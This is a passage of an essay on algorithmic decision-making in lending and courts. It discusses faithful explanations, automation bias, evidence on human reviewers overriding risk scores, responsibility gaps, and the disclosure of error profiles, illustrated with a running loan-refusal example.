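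These methods are still incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they studied a simplified replacement for the model, which may work differently from the original. Durán and Jongsma's objection that a second program also needs explaining applies to this replacement too. The best answer to it is an experiment like the one Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas, because they changed the original model and it responded as their explanation predicted. These methods also require access to the model's internals, which a bank's customers don't have and its auditors often don't either.

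### What would count as a faithful explanation

The experiments suggest a fairly practical standard. A faithful explanation should be a definite claim about what the output depended on, so that someone can test it on the model. It should be true for all the cases it is meant to cover, and it shouldn't omit a factor that the person needs to know about for her purpose. "The missed payment was important" is too vague to test. "Without the missed payment, and with the other 59 facts unchanged, the estimate would have been 0.84" meets the standard, provided the bank has run the network and got that result.

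*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* similarly proposes attaching a card to each explanation, stating in plain language what the user may and may not conclude from it. Each statement on the card would have to follow from a mathematical guarantee about that explanation. For SHAP in medical diagnosis, the card would include several explanations to show how stable they are, along with information about whether they connect to the prediction. In the example with the missed payment and the move, such a card should warn the applicant that she can't infer from her 0.35 what a correction would do.

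A bank could meet this standard for many specific questions about its network, but it couldn't fully explain how 52,200 weights produced 0.74. It could tell our applicant which records it used and how much each disputed fact changed her estimate. If she asked why the network treats missed payments so differently for different people, the bank probably couldn't give her a faithful answer, and it should admit this instead of giving her a plausible one.

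## Do people judge better when they review or receive an explanation?

A bank that can't fully explain its network may still hope that a loan officer will catch the network's mistakes. She reduces the total number of mistakes only if more than half of her overrides are right, which can be difficult even if she catches many mistakes. Suppose the network is wrong about 10 of every 100 applicants. The officer corrects half of these mistakes, which removes 5, but she also overturns 6 percent of the 90 right answers, which adds 5.4. The bank now makes 10.4 mistakes per 100 applicants instead of 10.

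More generally, suppose a machine is wrong in a share e of cases, and a reviewer overturns a share c of its wrong answers and a share w of its right ones. Her review reduces the number of mistakes only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

When e is 0.1, she has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. A better machine makes her task harder, because it leaves her fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. This is what the same officer does to three different machines:

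| Machine's mistakes per 100 cases | Mistakes she removes | Mistakes she adds | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.4 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.8 | 7.8 |

With the best machine, she would do harm even if she caught all 4 mistakes. Some of the moral arguments for a final judge don't depend on this calculation.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

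Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes two forms of it. People may fail to act because the system gave no alert, or they may follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. He cites research in which London police using live facial recognition judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

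The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes as ignoring a tool's recommendations after seeing that it can make mistakes. A reviewer needs to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference, which researchers call appropriate reliance. The same reviewer can make both mistakes, accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones.

*Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong automation bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell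 from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and real products may be wrong less often, so the size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals. But even the very experienced radiologists clearly gave up judgments they would have got right alone.

Doctors also fail to use good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Agarwal and colleagues for the claim that people discount AI when it is right. It also describes an experiment by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for doctors without it. That difference was not significant, and the model alone scored 92 percent.

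Language models may make it harder to tell good advice from bad, because their wrong answers are as well written as their right ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports studies finding that users take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts when they supervise coding agents, often treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

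### What hundreds of experiments show together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers about people working with generative AI. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 percent of those working alone. But in the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

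AI agents found and read the papers for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so it may contain errors. However, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by the same three researchers, found the same pattern two years earlier without using AI agents in this way. It covered 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. The two analyses have almost no studies in common, so the pattern seems to hold with generative AI too.

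The earlier analysis found losses in tasks where people chose between fixed options, which is what a loan officer does. It also found that the result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. One experiment used the same setup for several tasks, including these two:

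| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. People who were only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews had little idea which of the AI's answers to reject. This is a problem for the view that a human must make the final judgment, since institutions often buy a machine because it does better than their staff.

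But in both tasks the person and the AI looked at the same text or picture, so nobody had anything like our applicant's letter about her late wages. There is some evidence from real lending that such facts matter. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026) studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they collected and used more soft information, which is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to put into a standard form. They added less when they were tired, averse to algorithms, or had interests that conflicted with the company's.

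### Judges who overrule risk scores

Courts provide some of the best evidence on review in practice, because many American judges see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. Researchers can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed methods to address this problem, using the random assignment of cases to judges. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random.

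The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, according to the working-paper version of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that these better judges were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. Both groups could see information the algorithm didn't take into account, but only the better judges picked out what mattered. The study covered only 62 judges, so this comparison is tentative.

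In the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw recommendations from a risk score called the PSA were wrong about as often as judges who did not. Those who saw them followed them 70 percent of the time. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) sets out a method for such trials, in which the human makes every decision but sees a recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. Using this method, researchers found that the PSA alone would have been wrong more often than the judges, mainly because it was too harsh. Ignoring the score therefore probably did less harm here than in the courts that Angelova and colleagues studied.

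*Man and machine* concludes that judges show little sign of automation bias. In Virginia, the influence of a risk score on sentences declined over time. But judges can still resist a score unfairly. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations of leniency more often for black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool was meant to reform bail, but it increased racial disparities without increasing the total number of releases.

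Judges may also follow a score for reasons unrelated to the information it provides. Albright, an economist, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive recommendations. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common. Her results fit the idea that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a defendant they release commits a crime. If so, agreement between a judge and an algorithm isn't good evidence that the judge has checked the recommendation.

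### Do explanations help reviewers catch mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether reviewers who understand a model are better at spotting its errors. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. Some participants also saw the model's formula, a simple weighted sum, while others saw a black box. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

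Participants who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact black box, even though following them would have made their own estimates more accurate. The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model after making their own estimate:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

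Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. This measure didn't differ meaningfully between the two groups either.

The researchers planted a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it predicted far too high a price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Surprisingly, people who saw the formula corrected this prediction less than people who saw the black box, even though they could have worked out the error from the formula. The numbers probably distracted them from the odd apartment. When the researchers added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

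This counts against the hope that readable models will make reviewers more alert. But readability may still help a loan officer who already knows which item to question. Our applicant asks the officer in a letter to look at the missed payment, whereas the participants had no such prompt to look at the bathrooms.

Adding explanations to a black box has had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5 percent, not a significant further improvement. Green cites several experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which this happened even though the explanations were unrelated to how the algorithm worked.

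The two pooled analyses differ on this question. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference, and suggested that researchers should pay less attention to them. In 2026 they found that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. Perhaps the explanations that language models write are more useful than older ones. But the researchers call the 2026 result exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The gain is also measured against people working alone, so explanations could increase it just by persuading people to follow an AI that is usually right, which would improve average performance without helping anyone notice when the AI is wrong.

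### Reviewers who prefer not to know

All these experiments gave people an explanation whether or not they wanted one, but Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, let participants choose whether to see one. They acted as loan officers for a private American lender and allocated real loans of $10,000. They compared two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI and the other high risk. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports that the study had 2,512 participants and that low risk meant a default risk below 10 percent and high risk meant one above 90 percent.

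Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80 percent of participants chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and others received a dollar if the loan was repaid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to view the prediction and to skip the explanation. In a version that drew attention to checking for unfairness, they skipped it about 10 percentage points more often. This difference almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the information about race and gender with arbitrary details.

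The participants seem to have avoided explanations because they might have had to act on them. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, people were 7.4 percentage points more likely to divide the money equally when an explanation revealed that the AI had marked someone down for race or gender. Other people who were asked to judge these choices imposed 51 percent higher penalties on participants who had chosen not to find out.

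These were online participants with a dollar at stake, so professional loan officers might behave differently. Loan officers have more to lose if they discriminate, but also more to gain from loans that get repaid. Still, a bank that puts an explanation behind a button can't assume that its staff will press it, especially when the explanation would reveal something unwelcome.

Chan found that people can also misjudge how much an explanation is worth, in an experiment that did not involve fairness. An AI had rated a loan as high risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the two years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because they now knew that a rating based on the gap would be misleading.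 Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 percent. It rose, by 23.7 percent, only when someone walked them through the reasoning.

A loan officer who has our applicant's letter is in the same situation. The letter matters only if the missed payment lowered her estimate, so having it should make the officer want the explanation more. Chan's result suggests that many officers would instead feel they already knew enough.

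### When oversight protects a bad tool

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that most evidence suggests people cannot provide this oversight. He also thinks these policies do harm by reassuring the public about tools that governments should improve or abandon.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use it if it may not change any. He thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to influence sentences at all.

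Agencies can also describe the same tool in two ways. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise. When critics pointed to its limits, the service said it was only a "second opinion" that staff would review. Green adds that even a perfect reviewer can correct only the tool's mistakes. If tracking people with facial recognition is wrong for the police to do, more accurate matches don't make it right, and good oversight makes the practice harder to criticise.

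Some official guidance treats frequent disagreement with the machine as a sign that oversight is real. Green doubts this, and the arithmetic at the start of this section supports those doubts. The officer who overturned about 10 of every 100 answers looked independent, but the bank would have made fewer mistakes without her. An override rate can reveal that a reviewer never disagrees, but not whether a reviewer's disagreements are any better than random.

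Green's pessimism about reviewers may be a little too general. He notes that staff at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and that a minority of bail judges beat the algorithm when they overruled it. But his proposal doesn't require him to be right about every reviewer. He wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to give evidence that its form of oversight works, which it should be able to do if its reviewers catch mistakes. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

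### Designs that make review more selective

*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two main ways researchers have tried to reduce overreliance. One is to make people weigh the evidence for themselves, and the other is to tell them more about the system, through explanations or statements of how certain its outputs are. Training is another option, but Green reports that it reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

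A simple way to make people think for themselves is to ask for their own judgment before they see the machine's. Green cites studies in which this improved decisions. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes when they first estimated every price without it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that this gave people a chance to notice the odd apartments before the model's details overwhelmed them. A bank could ask the officer to record a provisional decision before showing her the score. This would take longer, and she might defend her first view too stubbornly.

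Dividing the work may be better than having a person repeat the machine's judgment. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers more direct evidence from 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the model's suggestions made people much more accurate when the model was right but didn't meaningfully help them when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of each question, without seeing the model's answers, didn't show this pattern.

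An institution can also divide cases between an AI and human reviewers. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared ways of reading chest X-rays for a dangerous lung condition. The AI was more accurate than doctors on easy images but less accurate on hard ones, and it was generally better at recognising when it was uncertain. When the AI read every image first and passed the uncertain ones to a doctor, the results were better than either achieved alone. The doctor doesn't review most of the AI's correct answers, so she can't mistakenly change them.

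Together, the last two studies suggest that a bank should send its officers the applications for which its network's estimates are least certain, and hide those estimates from them. Employees at Buijsman's health insurer similarly examine difficult claims without AI assistance. The bank's approach works only if it can reliably identify which estimates are uncertain. The network may produce a confident estimate from a file that contains someone else's missed payment, so our applicant would still need a way to demand a review herself.

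Incentives and attention matter too. In the study of small-business lending, evaluating officers on both the number and the quality of their loans made their soft information more valuable and reduced conflicts of interest, but it also worsened the effects of algorithm aversion and fatigue. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found that recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance, an effect that came from the more experienced recruiters. A bank might keep officers alert without buying a worse network by putting test files with known errors into their queue, which would also show how many errors they catch and how many good decisions they overturn.

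### Explanations that inform and explanations that reassure

Unlike reviewers, people who receive decisions have to decide whether to accept the outcome or fight it. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, reports the results.

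Explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 when they were told how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they were told how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust to people feeling respected.

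Fewer appeals are good only if the people who drop them would have deserved to lose. Suppose 10 of every 100 rulings are wrong. An explanation that informs people should make the 90 who rightly lost less likely to appeal and the other 10 more likely. An explanation that only reassures people makes all 100 less likely to appeal, including the 10 who should have won. Both can lower the average appeal rate, so the average can't distinguish them.

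The explanations may have made people less inclined to appeal by reassuring them. A general description of how an AI works can't show whether it went wrong in a particular person's case, yet it reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93-point reduction from an explanation of the recommendation itself. A court with a badly flawed system could perhaps get much the same effect by publishing an equally pleasant description of it.

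However, feeling respected has some value. Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish two reasons to let people contest a decision: to correct errors and to respect their dignity. A court that takes the trouble to explain its decision may deserve some of the trust it gains. But someone who wrongly lost her case also needs the error corrected, and an explanation that discourages her from appealing makes that less likely.

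Little is known about how people respond when a real court rules against them. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of the effects on people whose cases had gone through an AI-assisted process in the British justice system.

An institution can test which kind of explanation it is giving. A bank could show people invented refusals, half of which contain a mistake, such as a missed payment that the file shows was someone else's. If the bank's explanation informs people, those with a mistaken refusal should object more often than those with a correct one, and more often than people who received no explanation. The explanation "our system considers many aspects of your financial history" would probably fail this test. Listing the missed payment, with its date and the creditor's name, would give our applicant something to check.

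## Who answers for a decision that nobody can explain?

Suppose our applicant appeals and proves that the missed payment belonged to someone else. The bank corrects the record and lends her the money, but she also wants to know who was responsible for the refusal. The loan officer says she only followed the network's estimate. The bank's managers say they bought the network from a specialist company, whose engineers reply that the bank supplied the records and chose the cut-off. Nobody can explain exactly how the network arrived at 0.74, which seems to give everyone an excuse.

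A person who asks who answers for a decision might want accountability, blame or liability. Someone is accountable for a decision if they have to explain it, others can question them about it, and they can face consequences if their answers are not good enough. Blame is moral criticism, which is fair only if the person did something wrong. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or put it right.

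People and organisations often have to answer for mistakes that they are not to blame for. If a delivery driver injures a cyclist, his employer may have to pay compensation even though its managers did nothing wrong. A minister may have to answer to parliament for a mistake in her department, and resign over it, although she could not have known about it. Similarly, somebody may have to answer for the network's mistake even if nobody is to blame for it.

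### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument that learning machines leave nobody responsible, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It goes roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. A learning machine gets its rule from data and may keep changing it during use, so its makers and users can neither predict nor control its particular outputs.
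3. So neither its makers nor its users are responsible for those outputs.
4. If the machine is not responsible either, nobody is.

Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up such machines and would therefore have to face the gap. He meant the argument to apply to legal liability as well as moral responsibility.

The second premise is plausible for particular outputs, but the first seems too demanding. A company that sprays crops from a plane on a windy day can't predict whose garden the pesticide will reach, but we still hold it responsible for the damage. The bank is in a similar position. If tests show that the network misjudges 100 of every 1,000 applicants, the bank knows it will wrong some people, although it doesn't know which. It can reduce the number by testing more, moving the cut-off or offering a proper appeal.

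The argument is stronger when the kind of mistake is new. Suppose the network retrains itself every night and starts refusing people whose employers have changed payroll provider, a mistake that no reasonable test would have revealed. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the first few refusals. But somebody at the bank chose to let the network retrain itself, and the tracing condition for meaningful human control concerns such choices. Once the first complaints arrive, the bank can no longer claim ignorance. A gap in blame may sometimes exist, but it is much smaller than Matthias suggests, and it doesn't prevent a court from making the bank pay or a regulator from demanding answers.

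### Many hands and the nearest human

Helen Nissenbaum described a different difficulty, the problem of "many hands", in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people contribute to a system, each may seem to have done too little to be responsible for the harm it causes. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software had errors, the manufacturer had removed hardware locks that protected patients in earlier models, and technicians had become used to dismissing the machine's frequent error messages.

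Matthias worries that nobody has enough knowledge and control. In Nissenbaum's example, several people had some of each, so it is hard to work out how much responsibility each of them bears. Records of who decided what would help with that, but would do little about an unforeseeable mistake. Nissenbaum also wanted the makers of consumer software to be strictly liable for defects, so that they would pay for the harm even if nobody could prove they were careless. Victims could then get compensation without first finding the programmer at fault, and the makers would have a reason to prevent defects.

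Institutions can also settle the question too quickly by blaming whoever was closest to the accident. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots reacted badly. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' errors, but years of flying with automation had given them little practice at handling such a situation by hand.

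The loan officer could easily become a moral crumple zone. If she has four minutes for each file and sees only a score, she can't discover that a missed payment belongs to someone else. Her signature still makes the refusal look like her decision. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) calls this position "agency without authority". The bank should hold her responsible only for what she had the information, time and power to change. Otherwise it will discipline her for a fault in the process, and the next officer will make the same mistake.

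According to Montgomery, institutions say either that an automated system acted by itself or that a person reviewed the output and the decision was hers, whichever is more convenient. An easy remedy is to make the institution choose before anything goes wrong. If the bank has to name the person responsible for each kind of lending decision when it starts to use the network, it can't pick the account that suits it after a complaint.

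### Is the gap a choice?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that Matthias's gap exists. He argues that people hold one another responsible in several ways, such as judging the character an act reveals, asking for reasons and imposing sanctions. If one of these doesn't fit a case, the others may. The bank may not have refused our applicant out of anyone's ill will, but she can still ask why it relied on this network, and a regulator can fine the bank if it has no good answer.

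This is a good reply if the worry is that nobody will have to answer. It is less satisfying if someone has suffered a terrible harm and wants to know who deserves blame. Sometimes nobody does, as with some natural disasters, but people should accept that conclusion only after they have examined the choices behind the system.

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that people can always examine a computer system, so it is a mistake to call one inscrutable just because nobody can follow its calculations. People built the system for a purpose, and whoever put it into use decided that it was good enough for that purpose. They must have had grounds for that decision, even if the grounds were poor, and others can ask what they were. For example, an advertising company may be unable to explain why one person saw a particular advertisement, but it still knows that it pays for the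 system to bring in clicks and revenue.

Kroll distinguishes two ways to understand a system without reading its weights. The first is to read its design records, which should show who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. Engineers of safety-critical systems such as aircraft already write "assurance cases", documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended. The second is to study the system's inputs, outputs and effects in use. This helps when the owner won't release the design records, or when nobody could have foreseen during design how the system would affect people.

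Kroll gives the example of a lender whose model finds that well-dressed borrowers repay more often. Nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and people could easily borrow a suit, so the lender should reject the model when checking its validity. Kroll would call it malpractice to skip that check. Doctors can't foresee the result of every treatment, but they have to meet a standard of care, and he thinks those who control computer systems should too. He also rejects the comparison of harmful outputs with pollution that nobody could have foreseen, because it excuses a system's failures in advance.

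Kroll's argument largely answers Matthias, because Kroll holds people responsible for judging that the network was fit to use, which they could control, and not for predicting each output. The argument doesn't depend on every output having an explanation people can understand. Kroll opposes relying on an individual right to explanation, partly because explanations of single decisions don't reveal unfairness between groups. But our applicant wants an explanation of her own case, and a bank with excellent design records may still be unable to tell her why a missed payment counted so heavily.

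The records may also be missing or out of reach. Kroll admits that the people who need design records generally can't get them, and that authorities sometimes fail to act on evidence they already have. He attributes both problems to power. This seems right, but it means that calling opacity a choice does not remove it, because somebody still has to be able to make the bank choose differently.

### Publishing what a system is for

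Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose a way to put such choices before the public. They want institutions to publish four things:

- the goals of the system and the moral limits on it;
- how the designers translated those goals into something a computer can measure;
- how well the system performs by those measures, and how anyone tested this;
- evidence that the institution applies the same system to everyone.

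Their main example is a stadium that considers using facial recognition to keep out terrorists. Its goals are to prevent attacks, treat people fairly and avoid disrupting the match. The designers judge turning away an innocent fan to be exactly as bad as letting in a terrorist, so they train the system to make as few mistakes of either kind as possible. They define fairness as equal error rates across races and genders. The vendor should publish these choices, its test results and the conditions in which the system works best, such as good lighting.

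Security experts could then object that missing a terrorist is far worse than delaying a fan. Suppose 50,000 people attend and one is a terrorist. A system that catches him but also stops 50 innocent fans makes 50 mistakes, while an open gate makes one. By the vendor's measure the open gate is better, although it defeats the purpose of buying the system. People can notice this without understanding how the software compares faces, as long as they know what the vendor counts as a mistake.

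Loi and colleagues think that publishing goals also corrects a weakness of counterfactual explanations, which don't show why an institution judges people by certain facts. An applicant might learn that she would have got a loan if she were of another race and conclude that the bank discriminated against her. But the designers may have included race to make the error rates more equal between groups. That may not excuse using race, and the law may forbid it, but people can't debate it sensibly until they know the purpose.

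Loi and colleagues also use this proposal to justify some wrong decisions. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people's shares of goods can be just because they result from just institutions, even if nobody could justify each share separately. Similarly, they think all of a bank's decisions are justified, including those based on predictions that turn out to be false, if the bank's goals are legitimate, its network achieves them well enough and the bank applies the same rules to everyone. Perfect predictions are impossible, and better ones may cost too much or invade people's privacy. In their view, someone who asks for an exception is asking the bank to abandon consistency, like a hospital that allocates scarce treatment by lottery but skips the lottery for the head physician's son.

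This defence covers mistakes that a good procedure can't avoid, but not our applicant's missed payment, because the bank could have matched the record to the right person. Considering her letter about late wages is not like favouring the physician's son if the bank considers such letters from everyone. The bank can treat people consistently by publishing a rule for exceptions, but officers then need time to apply it.

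Consistency is also harder when developers retrain a model every few weeks, since two identical applicants may get different answers in March and April. Loi and colleagues want institutions to announce such changes and justify them by a considerable improvement in performance. The bank would need to keep the old version too, so that it could check a refusal from March against the model that produced it.

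### When opacity is deliberate

Loi and colleagues mostly describe what an honest institution should publish. Cofone and Strandburg suspect that many institutions prefer secrecy because it protects them, and call this deliberate opacity. A bank may be unable to explain its network's calculations, but the technology doesn't stop it from disclosing the training data, the system's aims or its error rates.

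Cofone and Strandburg explain the problem with a theory from economics. In a principal-agent problem, one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) but has different interests and knows more about what it is doing. For example, a homeowner who hires a builder can't easily see whether he used cheap materials behind the walls. Cofone and Strandburg argue that institutions that make serious decisions about people are agents of the public. This is the usual view of government agencies, and they extend it to private lenders, employers and landlords because discrimination and consumer protection laws require these companies to serve public purposes as well as their own.

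An institution may choose a cheap or convenient system whose mistakes harm other people, then resist disclosure because it would reveal that choice. Automation moves the important choices to whoever designs or buys the system, and they can still act out of self-interest. Amazon, for example, trained a CV-screening program on its own past hiring decisions, and the program put women at a disadvantage. The bias that had affected many decisions about individual applicants now entered through one decision, the choice of training data.

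Cofone and Strandburg also point out that an employer with more good applicants than jobs loses little by rejecting some of them. If a program wrongly rejects many qualified women, the employer can still fill its posts with qualified men, so it has little reason to look for the problem, even if nobody there wants to discriminate.

One can question whether a private bank is the public's agent. A motorist who obeys the speed limit serves a public purpose, but we wouldn't normally call her an agent of the public. The bank also has shareholders, who expect it to work for them. But most of the argument doesn't depend on the bank being the public's agent. It requires only that the bank's mistakes harm people who can't see how it makes decisions, and that the bank gains by keeping the process hidden.

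### What a pattern of errors shows

Cofone and Strandburg propose that institutions should have to disclose an error profile, which shows how often a system makes each kind of mistake and how those rates differ between groups. In lending, the mistakes are refusing people who would have repaid and approving people who will not. One of their examples is a cautious lender that denies credit to many reliable borrowers to avoid defaults.

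Suppose 1,000 people apply to such a lender, of whom 900 would repay and 100 would default. The lender refuses 20 percent of those who would repay and accepts 2 percent of those who would default. With a looser cut-off, those figures would be 5 percent and 20 percent. The lender earns $500 from each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default.

| | Strict cut-off | Looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|
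| Good applicants refused | 180 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Bad applicants accepted | 2 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Total mistakes | 182 | 65 |
| Lender's profit | $350,000 | $327,500 |

The strict cut-off produces almost three times as many mistakes, but the lender earns $22,500 more from it. The extra cost falls on 135 reliable people who don't get a loan. If each refusal costs them $1,000, they lose $135,000 in total. Anyone who has the first two rows can see, without knowing anything about the model, that the lender has put most of the cost of error on applicants. They can also see that somebody chose this, because a cut-off doesn't come from the training data.

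The pattern is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the lender did anything wrong. A small lender might have a good reason for it, because a few defaults could bankrupt it. Criminal trials also produce a very uneven pattern, since people accept that many guilty defendants go free so that few innocent ones go to prison. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want a rebuttable presumption, under which an institution has to justify a pattern that is lopsided or differs strongly between groups, and has to disclose more if it can't. They think society might reasonably want lenders to take more risks on student loans, for instance, because education benefits people other than the borrower.

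They think the oversight a system needs depends on how many mistakes it makes. If it makes few mistakes of either kind for every group, its designers have probably not neglected the public interest, and it needs less oversight. If it makes many mistakes of both kinds, its owner should usually have to disclose a great deal. Rough methods, such as a lottery or an age limit, can sometimes be justified when a more accurate decision would not be worth the resources it takes. The hardest cases are in between, because moderate accuracy may be a sensible compromise or a sign that nobody tried very hard.

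Differences in error rates between groups need careful interpretation. COMPAS, the program that scores offenders, made about as many mistakes for black as for white defendants overall. But among defendants who were not arrested again, it rated black defendants high risk more often than white defendants, and its mistakes about white defendants were more often lenient. Cofone and Strandburg regard such a pattern as a strong sign that designers have neglected the less powerful group, but Kroll notes that the COMPAS pattern follows mathematically from different arrest rates and the requirement that a score mean the same risk for everyone.

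In an invented example of how this can happen, each of two groups has 100 people. In both groups, 60 percent of those the program rates as high risk are arrested again, as are 20 percent of those it rates as low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 75 people, 45 arrested again | 25 people, 15 arrested again |
| Low risk | 25 people, 5 arrested again | 75 people, 15 arrested again |
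| Not arrested again | 50 | 70 |
| High risk but not arrested again | 30 (60% of the 50) | 10 (14% of the 70) |

A high rating means the same thing in both groups, yet harmless members of Group A are about four times as likely to receive one. The designers could have produced this result without neglecting anyone. But they chose which kind of equality to aim for, and they chose to predict arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. It is fair to ask them to defend both choices. A rebuttable presumption of bias seems the right response here, and a finding of bias based on the table alone would be premature.

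Cofone and Strandburg also claim that if two groups have the same error profile, it is reasonable to conclude the system is unbiased. This is too generous, since a model can make equally many mistakes about two groups and still reject one person because of her race, as Huang and Grote's discussion of discrimination showed.

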